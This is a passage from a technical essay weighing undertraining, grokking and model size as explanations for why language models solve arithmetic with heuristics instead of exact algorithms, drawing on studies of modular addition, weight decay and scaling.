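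Their explanation is crowding out, as in Huang and colleagues' account: training allocates each unit of a model's capacity to whatever lowers the loss most. Let $M$ be the capacity and $r$ the share of biographies, and let $p$ be the frequency of each fact within them. If the loss on web text falls as $A M^{-\alpha}$, then storing facts about people is worthwhile only when

$$r\,p > (1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$$

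The left side is the gain from one more unit of capacity on the biographies, and the right side is the gain on web text. Below the threshold, the best model of that size learns nothing from the biographies. A larger model has already learned the most useful things about web text, so the right side is smaller and rarer facts become worth storing. The formula predicts that the minimum frequency at which a fact is learned is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power $\alpha+1$, which is about 1.28 for their web text. They measured an exponent of 1.15.

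This supports only one version of the undertraining view. Raising the density of a task can make a model learn it when extra steps do not. But if the researchers are right about the cause, the model that ignores the biographies has finished training, and using a bigger model would work as well as adding more biographies. Their theory assumes an ideally trained model, though, and a finite training run can't show whether a model has hit a hard limit or a plateau that becomes extremely long when examples are spread thinly.

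Facts are also not algorithms, so the researchers repeated the experiment with two procedures, calculating the slope of the line through two points and finding the largest of 30 numbers. Both showed the same sharp thresholds in model size and in the share of the maths text that contained the task. Examples of the largest-number task made up less than 0.02% of that text. When the maths text was half of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy on new lists after fewer than 3,500 different examples. A task can therefore be very rare and still be above the threshold. But Gu and colleagues checked only the final answers, and a bag of heuristics could also get 60% of new problems right.

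### Comparing Pythia with Llama

If too few steps were the main problem, models with much more training should be closer to an exact algorithm. Pythia-6.9B trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, for a total of about 300 billion tokens, or 43 per parameter. Meta reports training Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is about 1,900 per parameter for the 8B model. Training is usually estimated to use computing power most efficiently at around 20 tokens per parameter, so Pythia-6.9B had about twice that amount and Llama3-8B had more than 90 times.

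Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in both Llama3-8B and a slightly smaller model trained on one-fiftieth as many tokens. Llama3-8B adds far more accurately, but with the same type of mechanism. This counts against the idea that extra training steps alone turn heuristics into an algorithm. A longer run of the same model would be stronger evidence, because these two models also differ in their training text and in how they split numbers into tokens. The evidence would be weaker still if Llama's neurons turned out to implement an imprecise version of the Clock algorithm.

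A defender of the undertraining explanation can reply that the total number of training tokens doesn't show how many examples of the task a model saw. In the biography experiments, the small model that learned none of the biographies from 512 billion tokens had seen about 7,300 tokens per parameter, nearly four times as many as Llama3-8B. So even extreme training on the whole mixture doesn't guarantee that a model learns a rare part of it.

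The reply creates a problem, because that same model had also seen every person thousands of times. If sums are about equally common in the two training texts, Llama3-8B saw some 50 times as many as Pythia-6.9B, and the defender has to explain why those were not enough. The best answer is probably that most of them were short sums that heuristics already solve, so what matters is the density of sums on which the heuristics fail, such as those with long chains of carries. This is plausible, but it does not explain the failure until someone counts such sums in the training text and finds out how many a model needs.

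### Training on nothing but sums

Density is not an issue when a model trains only on the task. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, with each digit as a separate token. Column addition starts with the units, but the model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. It learned them in the same order when the answers were written backwards, which should make column addition easier. Its errors were scattered around the right answer with a narrowing spread, as they would be if the model were gradually improving an approximation.

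The reason for this order resembles the difficulty with parity. The units digit of the answer depends on the units digits of all four numbers, and knowing three of them doesn't narrow it down at all. The thousands digit does allow partial credit, because a large first number makes a large sum more likely. Zhao and colleagues express this with *mutual information*, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $a_i$ is a digit of the first number, $e_i$ the digit of the answer in the same column, and $c_{i-1}$ the carry out of that column, then

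$$I(a_i; e_i) = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad I(a_i; e_i \mid c_{i-1}) > 0$$

A single digit becomes informative once the model has information about the carry, which it gets by learning the next digit to the left. To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the backwards answers with a random one. After 400,000 steps, the model was still guessing most of the lower digits.

In the standard setup, the model eventually learned all four digits with further training. Before the last drop in the error, it could estimate sums but not calculate them, and it would have been wrong to conclude then that this was its limit. In a separate task, comparing two four-digit numbers, performance got worse between about 200 and 500 steps because learning when to answer "equal" interfered with comparing the thousands digits. The model later recovered.

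The model made more lasting errors when sorting. It sometimes recombined the digits of two numbers, for instance turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. Near the end of training it made errors on 1.7% of ordinary test lists, but it mixed up digits in 6.6% of lists designed so that two digit positions gave opposite orders. These runs lasted fewer than 10,000 steps, so undertraining remains a possible explanation.

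Larger models with 20 million and 100 million parameters, and a fine-tuned Pythia-1B, also learned the higher digits first. Writing out intermediate steps in the training examples didn't remove this pattern either. The paper presents this as evidence that scaling doesn't solve the problem, but it compares the order of learning at intermediate points and doesn't show whether larger models end up with more or fewer errors.

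Undertraining has the most difficulty explaining what happened when the researchers changed how the model represents the positions of tokens. The standard setup gives each position its own learned vector. With either of two methods based on relative position, and with the answers written backwards, the model learned the other three digits but not the units. This was after more than two million steps, or about a thousand passes over a million sums with no other text in between. One of the two methods, rotary embedding, is also used in the Pythia and Llama models, although Llama 3's larger number tokens make a direct comparison difficult. A still longer run might have succeeded. But a model of about the same size learned the units digit from the same data with a different representation of position, so the number of steps and examples can't be the whole explanation.

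## The case for grokking

In the parity and biography experiments, the plateau came while the networks were still failing on their training data. Grokking is stranger because the plateau begins after the network has fitted its training examples, when further changes can barely reduce the training loss. If this can also happen in language models, a bag of heuristics that works well on the training text could later be replaced by an exact algorithm.

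Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the effect in *Grokking* (2022), using a transformer of about 400,000 parameters. They trained it on half of the entries in a table of division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. (In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock.) Every number was a separate token without visible digits, so the network could learn what the symbols meant only from how they combined.

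The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the unseen half, its accuracy barely improved for 100,000 steps and came close to 100% only after about a million. The loss on that half rose until about step 100,000, presumably because the network was assigning higher probability to its wrong answers.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For a table of permutations of five objects, a training set of 25–30% of the entries was barely enough. In that range, removing one percentage point of the data increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%, so removing five points made it five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training entries hardly changed. With much more data, accuracy on the training and unseen entries rose roughly together. Grokking therefore seems to need a training set that is large enough to determine the rule but small enough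 to memorise.

The network did not generalise on some tables. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it only memorised the entries it was trained on, even when given 95% of the table. But these runs lasted 100,000 steps, a tenth as long as the famous one, so they don't show whether the network would have generalised with more training.

### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what a network has learned once it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Power and colleagues had found that random noise during training helps a network to generalise. This network had no sampling noise, because every step used all the training pairs, but it still memorised them quickly and generalised after about 10,000 steps.

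This is the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in language models. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the logit of each possible answer $c$ is approximately

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

where $p$ is the modulus, $k$ runs over a few frequencies, and $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each. If $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or $p$, so every cosine is 1. For any other $c$ they are all below 1.

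With $p = 7$, for example, 3 + 5 is 8, which wraps around to 1. Two frequencies of equal strength give these values:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=2$ | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The sum peaks at $c=1$. With the first frequency alone, 0 and 2 score within 0.38 of the right answer. The second frequency gives 0 and 2 low scores, and its highest-scoring wrong answers are 4 and 5, so adding the frequencies widens the margin to 1.6. Combining frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. With $p = 113$, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

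The network's starting vector for each number contains the cosine and sine of that number at these frequencies. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two numbers according to

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

with $w = 2\pi k/p$, and a matching identity for the sine. The output weights turn the result into the cosines in the table. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the combining step in language models, but Nanda and colleagues found it in their small network. For $k=41$, the largest terms in one direction of the MLP's activations were the two products on the right-hand side, with coefficients of 44.8 and −44.8.

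They also tested the explanation by editing the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing every wave not in the formula lowered it by 70%. The network's small departures from the algorithm therefore made it slightly worse. This is about as clear a case of a correct circuit as researchers have found, and ordinary training produced it after a long period in which the network seemed only to have memorised.

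### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the final network used, they used two measures to check how much earlier versions relied on them. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only those frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the algorithm alone becomes better at the task. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm for answers it had memorised.

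Up to step 1,400, excluded loss fell along with the training loss. The network was memorising, and the five frequencies contributed nothing. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was replacing memorised answers with calculated ones, even though the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The sum of the squared weights also fell during this period, which suggests that weight decay caused the change.

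Test accuracy jumped only in the final phase, between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply and the network lost its memorising components. Until then, those components had presumably been interfering with the algorithm on pairs they had not stored. The sudden improvement therefore came at the end of a gradual process, similar to the growth in weights that Barak and colleagues saw during the plateau on parity.

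Both measures are hard to apply to a language model because they depend on knowing the final algorithm. Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by looking at a network that had already grokked, and they say they have no way to predict when a switch will happen. Researchers could test a language model's checkpoints for a particular algorithm, such as the Clock or column addition, but failing to find it would be evidence only against that algorithm, and the model could still be learning another.

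### Confidence per unit of weight

Why would a network give up memorised answers that are all correct? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the fact that training with weight decay lowers the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the training examples. In the second term, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights (the squared *norm*), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay.

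Even after the network gets every training example right, it can lower the first term by becoming more confident, for instance by raising the probability of the correct answer from 99% to 99.9%. This requires larger logits and therefore larger weights, which increase the second term. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large logits from a small weight norm.

Suppose that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit both contribute to the logit of the right answer, and that the generalising one is more efficient. If training weakens the memorising circuit a little and strengthens the generalising one to compensate, the network's predictions on the training examples stay the same but its weights get smaller, so the total loss falls. Gradient descent can repeat this exchange until the generalising circuit dominates, and accuracy on new examples rises only then.

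The delay also requires the network to learn the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one. To show that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and the other only on the training examples. Gradient descent could change only how strongly each table contributed. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, the simulation showed the usual grokking curve. When both strengthened equally fast, the test loss fell immediately. When the generalising table was less efficient, it never grew, and the test loss stayed high throughout. Longer training therefore helps only if the exact algorithm is the more efficient solution.

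Varma and colleagues leave open the question of why real networks learn generalising circuits more slowly, but they do argue that those circuits should need less weight. A memorising circuit needs extra weight to store each example added to the training set. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for the new example, so it needs no more. Memorising should therefore take less weight when there are only a handful of examples, and generalising should take less when there are many. The *critical dataset size* is the point at which the two need the same weight.

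To check this, they measured the two kinds of circuit separately. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that over 95% of the logits' size came from the waves of the Clock algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, but the generalising networks did not. The size of the weights needed also varied a lot between runs with different initial weights, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than some generalising ones. So near the critical dataset size, the solution a network learns depends partly on chance.

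### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the theory is right, a network should lose a perfect algorithm when its dataset shrinks below the critical size, because memorising the remaining examples takes smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they learned the algorithm, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was large enough, the networks still solved the pairs it left out. Below a sharp threshold, their accuracy on those pairs fell to almost zero. The threshold was the same for a range of weight decay strengths, as the theory predicts, because stronger weight decay penalises both circuits more. The result also held for other algorithmic tasks.

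This is the most convincing evidence for the theory. The algorithm already solved every example in the subset, and the subset contained nothing new that could have overwritten it. A theory in which networks find the algorithm by chance after a long search doesn't predict that they will later lose it. The result also makes it harder to interpret the test of building a correct circuit into a language model by hand. If the circuit faded during further training, the cause might be too little variety in the training data rather than anything about the network.

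Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture and get only some of the new examples right. The researchers looked for this *semi-grokking* by training 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six ended training with clearly partial generalisation, including one with 83% test accuracy. This is weaker support, because six cases in 200 is not many and a mixture was possible under the theory but not required.

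Many of the other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before they generalised fully, and some went through several plateaus. Varma and colleagues suspect that each time accuracy rose, the network was switching to a generalising circuit that was more efficient than the last but slower to learn. So a network can get a good share of new problems right for a long time and still later learn a better circuit.

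These datasets contained 12–16% of all pairs, about half as many as Nanda and colleagues used, but were still somewhat above the estimated critical size. The algorithm was typically the more efficient solution, but the training time needed to learn it grows so fast as the dataset shrinks that some runs never reached it.

### How long the delay lasts

Efficiency determines which circuit should win but not when. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, a preprint from March 2026, propose a formula for the number of steps between fitting the training data and generalising:

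$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of the training steps), $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, and the two norms are the network's norm just after it has memorised and its norm after it has generalised. Weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so if nothing else changed the weights, the norm would shrink exponentially. The time it takes to shrink from the first norm to the second would then be the logarithm of their ratio divided by the rate of shrinking.

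They tested this on addition modulo 97 with half of the pairs, in ten runs for each strength of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 1, the delay shortened roughly as predicted. At 2 and above, weight decay was so strong that the networks never built up the large weights of a memorised solution, and most failed to generalise. Truong and colleagues attribute the failures at 0.01 and below to the lack of a gap between the two norms. But those runs ended after 15,000 steps, and the formula implies a delay of around 100,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.01, so those networks may have been undertrained.

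The law is only approximate. Across seven moduli, the measured delays correlated well with its predictions (0.91). But when the researchers cut the learning rate to a twentieth, the time to generalise increased about 120-fold, whereas the law predicts a 20-fold increase unless the norms change too. Their forecasts of the delay, made at the moment of memorisation, were off by 35% on average.

Their explanation of the shrinking rate is also doubtful. They measured a 0.14% fall in the squared norm per step, compared it with a weight decay of 0.1% per step, and concluded that the AdamW optimiser speeds up the decay. But if every weight shrinks by 0.1%, the squared norm shrinks by 0.2%. The measured rate is lower than that, probably because the gradient keeps pushing up the weights that the network still needs.

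Other work supports the idea that weight norms control the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found that training loss is low for any weight norm above a certain size, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training data early but generalise only after weight decay has brought the norm into that range. Using this explanation, the researchers produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks, which shows that learning an algorithm does not have to involve a long delay.

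Grokking doesn't require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. They also caused it on algorithmic tasks by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. So a delayed rise in test accuracy is poor evidence that a network has switched from one circuit to another, unless someone also examines the network's internals.

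### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency theory depends on weight decay, but the network that took a million steps to learn division was trained without it. Power and colleagues left it out to show how late generalisation can come. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most alternatives. But Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

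Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, so that the speed of the switch depends on both this tendency and weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows as weight decay weakens but doesn't always disappear. The suggestion also makes the theory harder to refute, because they did not measure this tendency.

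Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, published in October 2026, prove that grokking can happen for a different reason. Their model has to predict a label $y$, which is either +1 or −1. One input feature, $x_1 = \varepsilon y$, always reveals the label but is very small. The other $d$ features, $z_1$ to $z_d$, are random noise. The model's output is

$$f(x) = u\,v\,x_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_j$$

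and it learns $u$, $v$ and the weights $w_j$ from $n$ training examples.

With 400 examples and 360 noise features, some combination of the noise happens to match most of the training labels. The model finds it quickly and reaches high training accuracy without learning anything useful. But the noise can't reproduce all the labels exactly, and the remaining error slowly pushes up $u$ and $v$. This takes a long time because $x_1$ is small and because the gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$ and vice versa, so both grow slowly while they are small. The length of the plateau is roughly

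$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-d/n)}$$

multiplied by a factor that depends on the starting values and the required accuracy. Making $x_1$ ten times smaller makes the plateau ten times longer.

None of this requires weight decay, which can even prevent the model from generalising. Because $x_1$ is small, the model needs large values of $u$ and $v$ to use it (about 10 each when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01), and weight decay pushes them down. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, the model never reached 95% test accuracy. The generalising solution needs larger weights than fitting the noise does, and the model learns it only because it removes the remaining training error. If there are more noise features than examples, the model can fit all the training labels without $x_1$, and in Gning and Dohmatob's analysis it ends up no better than chance.

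This model is very simple and receives the right feature as an input, whereas a transformer has to construct a carrying procedure or a clock from its tokens. Still, it shows that late generalisation can come from leftover training error as well as from the penalty on large weights. Leftover error may matter more for language models, because their training loss never reaches zero. But a model that is still slowly reducing its training error is also undertrained in the ordinary sense, so this version of the grokking explanation is largely the same as the undertraining explanation.

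### A plateau before a switch

Together, these results make the best argument for grokking as an explanation of the bag of heuristics. Each heuristic covers only some inputs, so handling more kinds of sums takes more heuristics and more weight, while an exact algorithm needs the same weight however many sums there are. With enough varied sums, the algorithm should need less weight than the heuristics. It could then grow for a long time before it affects the model's accuracy. If Nanda and colleagues had stopped training at step 5,000, their network would have looked, on the usual curves, as if it had memorised its training pairs and stopped improving. Pythia-6.9B, which still uses heuristics at step 143,000, could be at a similar stage.

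The case for grokking is an analogy with networks trained on a single task. The analogy holds for a language model only if the model sees the same examples repeatedly, has fitted them, is under pressure to keep its weights small, and can implement the algorithm with smaller weights than the heuristics need.

The most obvious difference is repetition. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on each of about 3,800 pairs thousands of times, while a language model in ordinary pretraining is trained on nearly every text only once. Short sums are an exception, because there are only about 90,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, and the common ones must appear in many different texts. Longer sums rarely recur. A constant supply of new sums should favour the algorithm, since memorising them all would take up more of the model's capacity, but small networks given plentiful data also learned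 the algorithm without a delay. So if a model has been trained on plenty of varied sums and still lacks the algorithm, a delayed switch from memorising is not an obvious explanation.

It is also unclear whether the models have fitted their training data. Llama3-8B is at least close, getting 97% of short additions right. Pythia-6.9B gets 30%, so for addition it looks more like a network still learning its training examples than one that has fitted them but not yet generalised. The mechanism that Gning and Dohmatob describe could still apply to Pythia-6.9B, because that mechanism depends on leftover error.

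Large models usually train with weight decay, but it acts slowly. At a typical learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, a weight that nothing else maintained would take about 23,000 steps to halve, compared with about 700 in Nanda and colleagues' network. Many neurons in a language model also contribute to more than one task, so training on other tasks may preserve weights that are no longer needed for arithmetic.

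The most important condition is that the algorithm needs smaller weights than its rival to reach the same confidence, and no one has measured this for arithmetic in a language model. The argument about critical dataset size assumes that the rival solution needs larger weights with each new example. This is true of a lookup table but much less so of a heuristic, since one range rule can cover thousands of sums, including many that the model has never seen. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation relies on there being nothing between the memorising and the generalising circuits, and that they expect realistic models to contain many circuits that differ in the weights they need and in how fast they are learned. Heuristics are intermediate circuits of this kind. A model might then replace poor heuristics with better ones over a long period without ever making a single switch to the algorithm.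 And if some set of heuristics gives the same confidence on the training text with smaller weights than the algorithm, weight decay would help to keep the heuristics in place, however long the training continued.

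## The case for model size

A model may lack the exact algorithm because the network is too small to hold it or uses its neurons for other tasks. In either case, a larger network could learn the correct circuit from the same text.

For short addition, a plain lack of parameters is easy to rule out. Song and Ye trained small transformers on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and the models stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 300 contains roughly 840,000 bits, so at that rate it would fit into about a million parameters, around 0.01% of Llama3-8B. An algorithm should need even fewer parameters, and Nanda and colleagues' network learned all of addition modulo 113 with 512 neurons.

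A lack of layers is harder to rule out. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a calculation with several sequential steps needs at least that many layers. To answer a two-hop question, for instance, a model has to identify Michelle before the layer that looks up her birth year, however many neurons each layer has. *Reason to Rote* (2025) tested small transformers on four-digit addition and two-hop questions, with some wrong answers mixed into the training data. Four layers of width 256 were enough for addition, but perfect accuracy on new two-hop questions took a larger model. The four-layer model also memorised all the wrong answers to the sums, while a model with eight layers of width 128 did not memorise them all. The paper attributes the difference to width, but the deeper model also has only about half as many weights in its layers.

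Combining facts may also take more parameters than storing them. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025), language models learned the links in a knowledge graph and had to infer missing ones. With enough training, smaller models reached the same minimum loss as larger ones, provided they met a minimum size that grew roughly in line with the graph's complexity. At that size, models handled at most 0.008 bits of graph information per parameter, about a hundredth of the storage rate for random labels, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

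### Which features a small model learns

The loss formula that Huang and colleagues start from also gives a rough idea of how large a difference in size more training can't make up for. Its exponents are about 0.46 for parameters and 0.51 for data. Suppose a large model with $N_l$ parameters has trained on the amount of text that makes the best use of its computing power. The formula then puts its avoidable loss at about $1.9A/N_l^{0.46}$. A smaller model with $N_s$ parameters and unlimited text still has a loss of $A/N_s^{0.46}$, so it can't catch up if

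$$\frac{N_s}{N_l} < 1.9^{-1/0.46} \approx 0.25$$

By this estimate, a model with less than a quarter of the parameters stays behind however long it trains.

To find out which tasks account for the gap, the researchers trained linear networks on 32 regression tasks at once, through a shared layer of $N$ neurons. Task $k$ made up a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, and its answers depended on several features of the input with strengths $\lambda_{k,1}$, $\lambda_{k,2}$ and so on. They proved that the best network of width $N$ represents the $N$ features with the highest *utility*:

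$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Suppose that a common task makes up 85% of the examples and a rare one 15%, and that the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4 and 1/9. A feature's utility is its strength times the frequency of its task, so the common task's features have utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, while the rare task's strongest feature has 0.15. A network with two neurons uses both for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, although a single neuron could represent the rare task's main feature. With a third neuron, the network would learn that feature too.

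Trained networks followed this order closely. Frequency alone did not predict the order when the tasks also differed in complexity, because a strong feature of a rare task can have more utility than a weak feature of a common one.

Most runs lasted 100,000 steps. To check that the narrow networks were not undertrained, the researchers extended the runs for six widths to a million steps. The loss on tasks beyond a network's capacity stayed near what it would get by always guessing the average. Unlike the plateau on parity, this plateau should not end, because even the best network of that width leaves out the features for those tasks.

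### Overwriting between encounters

A wide network has room for a rare task but still has to learn it from examples that come far apart. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with one neuron that two tasks share. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the neuron's current direction and the direction that the common task needs, with the rare task needing 90 degrees. When $\theta$ is small, a step on the rare task multiplies it by about $1+2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and a step on the common task multiplies it by about $1-2\eta$. After $G$ common steps, the remaining angle is

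$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, a single neuron keeps 82% of its progress on a rare task after 10 training steps on a common task, and 14% after 100. In a simulation with two neurons, each neuron specialised in one task, and training on the common task stopped overwriting progress on the rare one.

Width also helps because a task changes the network only through the network's remaining error on that task. The researchers prove that the combined gradient from the common tasks is at most $2\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\,\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the part of those tasks that the network has not yet learned and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the utility of their strongest feature. A network wide enough to learn the common tasks almost completely therefore gets only weak updates from them, which do little damage to what it has learned from rare examples.

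They tested this by withholding the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then putting all the missed examples into a single batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but lost it before the next, while wide ones kept enough to build on. Learning therefore depended on the gaps between examples as well as their total number. Overwriting may also partly explain why, in Gu and colleagues' experiments, a model learned less from the same number of biography tokens when more web text came between them.

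### Injected tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They assigned each of 100 unrelated tokens a hidden value from 0 to 99 and inserted short sequences built from these tokens into the training text. In the comparison task, one of two label tokens followed each pair, such as "address analyze", depending on which word had the higher value. In the modular addition task, a third token followed each pair, and its value was the sum of the first two values modulo 100. They used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and half for testing.

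Larger models learned both tasks from less frequent examples and could also answer the unseen pairs. On modular addition, only the larger models trained on frequent examples grokked.

At 10 to 100 comparisons per batch, size mainly affected how quickly models learned. Models with the same loss on ordinary text had roughly the same loss on the comparisons, whatever their size. At one comparison per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving. The larger models also did better at equal compute, so their advantage did not come only from using more compute per training step.

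The 20-million-parameter model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, so ordinary undertraining is an unlikely explanation. It remains possible because the runs lasted only about 50,000 steps. With one comparison per batch, a model saw each training pair about ten times. The researchers also used the same learning rate for every size, although small models often train better with a higher one.

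The successful models had learned more than a set of shortcuts. In the comparison task, the researchers found a single direction in the first layer that represented the order of the tokens, and moving a token along it had the expected effect on the answer in 96% of cases. In modular addition, they found waves like those in the Clock algorithm. Both kinds of structure were more common in models that did well on unseen pairs. This is the best evidence that a larger language model can learn something close to a correct circuit when a smaller one trained on the same text does not.

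They also compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would most improve the comparisons. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.0001. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine averaged 0.10, and the overall gradient's alignment with the task swung widely from batch to batch. A gradient with a positive cosine would by itself improve the comparisons, so the swings are better evidence of interference than the average. Such swings are expected in a narrow network, where unrelated directions overlap more because there are fewer dimensions.

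### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a more general theory with a similar order of learning. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills, or *quanta*, each of which a network has either learned or not. If the network learns the most frequently used skills first, and the $k$-th skill is useful on a share of examples proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then the loss after learning $n$ skills is

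$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

This would explain why average loss falls smoothly with model size while particular abilities appear suddenly. If each skill takes up $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ of them. If learning a skill also requires $\tau$ examples that use it, the $n$-th skill takes $\tau/p_n$ training examples, where $p_n$ is the share that use it. A model can therefore lack a skill because it has too few parameters or too little data, and increasing one doesn't help if the other is the limit.

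The researchers tested the theory on 500 parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law, using networks with 10 to 500 neurons. Average loss fell smoothly as the networks got wider, but individual tasks went from unlearned to learned at particular widths, roughly from most to least frequent.

The results on real text were less regular. The average loss of the first six Pythia models fell as a power of their size, with an exponent of 0.083, but Pythia-6.9B, the model in Nikankin and colleagues' checkpoint study, did not fit the trend. The predictions for most individual tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of improving sharply at one. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens *polygenic*, after traits that depend on many genes, because several skills each improve the prediction a little.

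If a model solves a sum with a bag of heuristics, that sum would be polygenic in this sense, with each heuristic counting as a skill. The theory therefore implies only that a larger model learns the next most useful skills, which may be more heuristics rather than the algorithm for addition.

The theory also treats skills as independent, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises it for largely ignoring how they build on one another. In arithmetic, carrying is useless until a model can add digits, so frequency alone can't determine when the model learns to carry. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes a competing account in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) accepts that skills are discrete but questions when they are learned. The quantization model assumes that a skill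 half as common takes twice as long to learn. The paper considers this reasonable only for plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with optimisers that rescale the gradient. In its alternative "domino" model, skills follow one another at roughly equal intervals, so rare skills would need much less extra training.

### Faster memorisation in larger models

Song and Ye wanted to explain why their larger networks memorised before they generalised, so they varied only the width of two-layer transformers that learned division modulo a prime $p$ from half of the table. They measured two times in epochs, or passes through the training data. The generalisation time, $T_{\text{gen}}$, is how long a model takes to get 99% of the other half of the table right. The memorisation time, $T_{\text{mem}}$, is how long a model of the same size takes to fit 99% of an equally large training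 set with random labels, where there is no rule to find.

For ten primes from 97 to 139, they fitted these formulas:

$$T_{\text{gen}} \approx 8.0\times10^{8}\;p^{-0.45}\,P^{-1.11} \qquad T_{\text{mem}} \approx 2.9\,e^{15.5f} \qquad f = \frac{K}{0.785\,P}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $K$ is the number of bits in the training labels, so $f$ is the share of the model's storage capacity that the labels would fill. For $p = 113$, $K$ is about 43,000 bits. With 100,000 parameters, the formulas give around 15,000 epochs to memorise and 270 to generalise. With 200,000 parameters, they give about 210 and 120 epochs, and the two times are equal at around 240,000 parameters.

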